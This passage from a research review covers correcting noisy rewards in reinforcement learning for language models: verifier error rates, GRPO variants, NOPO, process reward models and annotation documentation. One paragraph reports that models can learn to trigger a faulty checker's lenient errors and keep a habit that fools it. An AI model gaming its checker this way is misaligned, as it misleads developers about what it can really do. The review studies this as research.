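| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

By the researchers' argument, correcting the reward alone should have made no difference, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points in one case and rose by 0.8 in the other. The full correction gained less than 3 points, so chance or details of the software may matter as much as the correction does.

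The largest gain, from 52.5% to 59.2% for a Llama model, came with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the spread. In that version, the correction only multiplies the differences between rewards by 1 / (1 − L − H), or 1.7 for AceMath, so giving the uncorrected reward 1.7 times as much weight should work equally well. The estimated L of 2% may be too low, since an altered number is probably easier to notice than a mistake the language model makes itself.

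Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, measured an AI judge's error rates without planting errors. They set aside a third of their tasks, established whether an agent had completed each one, and compared the results with the judge's verdicts. They measured the rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux because the judge's errors differed between systems. Training on corrected rewards raised success rates by 5.1 points more than training on the raw verdicts. Using separate rates for each system still assumes that, within a system, the judge is equally likely to mistake a failed task for a success whatever the agent did.

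One variant needs only H, which Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, estimate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. The recheck covers only rejected answers, so it can reveal harsh errors but not lenient ones, the reverse of an audit of unmarked responses.

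More computation may not substitute for correcting errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the accuracy gap persisted when two small models generated many more answers per question, although Rad and colleagues' theory implies that constant noise only slows learning.

If a model can learn to trigger lenient errors, L rises during training and any rate measured beforehand becomes outdated. Egashira and colleagues tried using a perfect checker for some training steps. One step in ten was enough to rescue most runs that had stopped improving, but runs that had collapsed needed one in two. The models usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker, but learned to combine it with correct answers.

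For process reward models, a developer can look for the cause of each error instead of assuming an error rate. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses a language model to find completions that succeeded only because they corrected the step being labelled, and stops counting them as successes. The reward model then replaces labels that differ sharply from its own scores and is trained again. On OlympiadBench, the share of faulty solutions in which it found the first error rose from 12.6% to 22.5% after the first stage and 35.8% after the second, while it still accepted about 60% of correct solutions. Changing the cut-off could not have done this, because it would have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other. However, the second stage could reinforce the reward model's mistakes if the model is confident in them.

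### Learning only from rejections

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (November 2026) introduces NOPO, a method that avoids estimating error rates. A failed test proves a program wrong, but a passed test doesn't prove it right, so NOPO makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. It stops lowering a rejected answer's probability once the answer is much less likely than it was before training. It also scales each update by the share of a question's 16 answers that passed. If all 16 failed, the model learns nothing from the question, because the failures would teach it what to avoid without indicating what to write instead.

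The table shows the share of CodeContests programming problems that a small model solved in at least one of several attempts.

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO is best when the model gets many attempts, but GRPO is far better when it gets only one. A user who wants a single answer would prefer the GRPO model, unless the system can reliably pick the right program from many. NOPO also depends on the checker catching a good share of wrong answers. In olympiad mathematics, where the model checked its own work and caught only about a tenth of its mistakes, the larger of the two models did slightly better with GRPO.

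The same principle does not necessarily apply to human labels. On CodeContests, about 20% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong, and no rejected program was right. In the running example, 93% of the unmarked responses are acceptable, while 90% of the flags are correct. Although L is high, problems are rare enough that a blank is still slightly more reliable than a flag. A developer who discarded the blanks would lose mostly accurate labels and keep the harsh errors.

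### What the documentation has to state

Applying these corrections to a published dataset requires knowing how its labels were produced. But Gooding and colleagues found little or no discussion of interface design in work that trains summarisation models on human feedback. A general assurance of quality is no substitute for this information. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to help recheck 100 annotations that had already passed human quality control, and found 26% of them wrong.

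Useful documentation would include:

- the screen itself, with the instructions, any answers selected or suggested in advance, and any extra work that followed a particular answer
- what the file contains when an annotator leaves something blank, skips it or never sees it
- the original votes, including "unsure", and the rule that turned them into labels
- how many flagged and unmarked items somebody rechecked, how they chose them, who judged them and by what standard
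- the number of errors found in each group, broken down by the type of content where possible
- the results for planted items, with a description of how the errors were made

For the running example, the audit entry could be this short: "Blank means no problem. We rechecked all 156 flags and found 16 wrong. We rechecked a random 300 of the 844 unmarked responses and found 21 bad." Anyone can use these numbers to calculate L, H and their uncertainty, and choose a correction that suits their use of the data.
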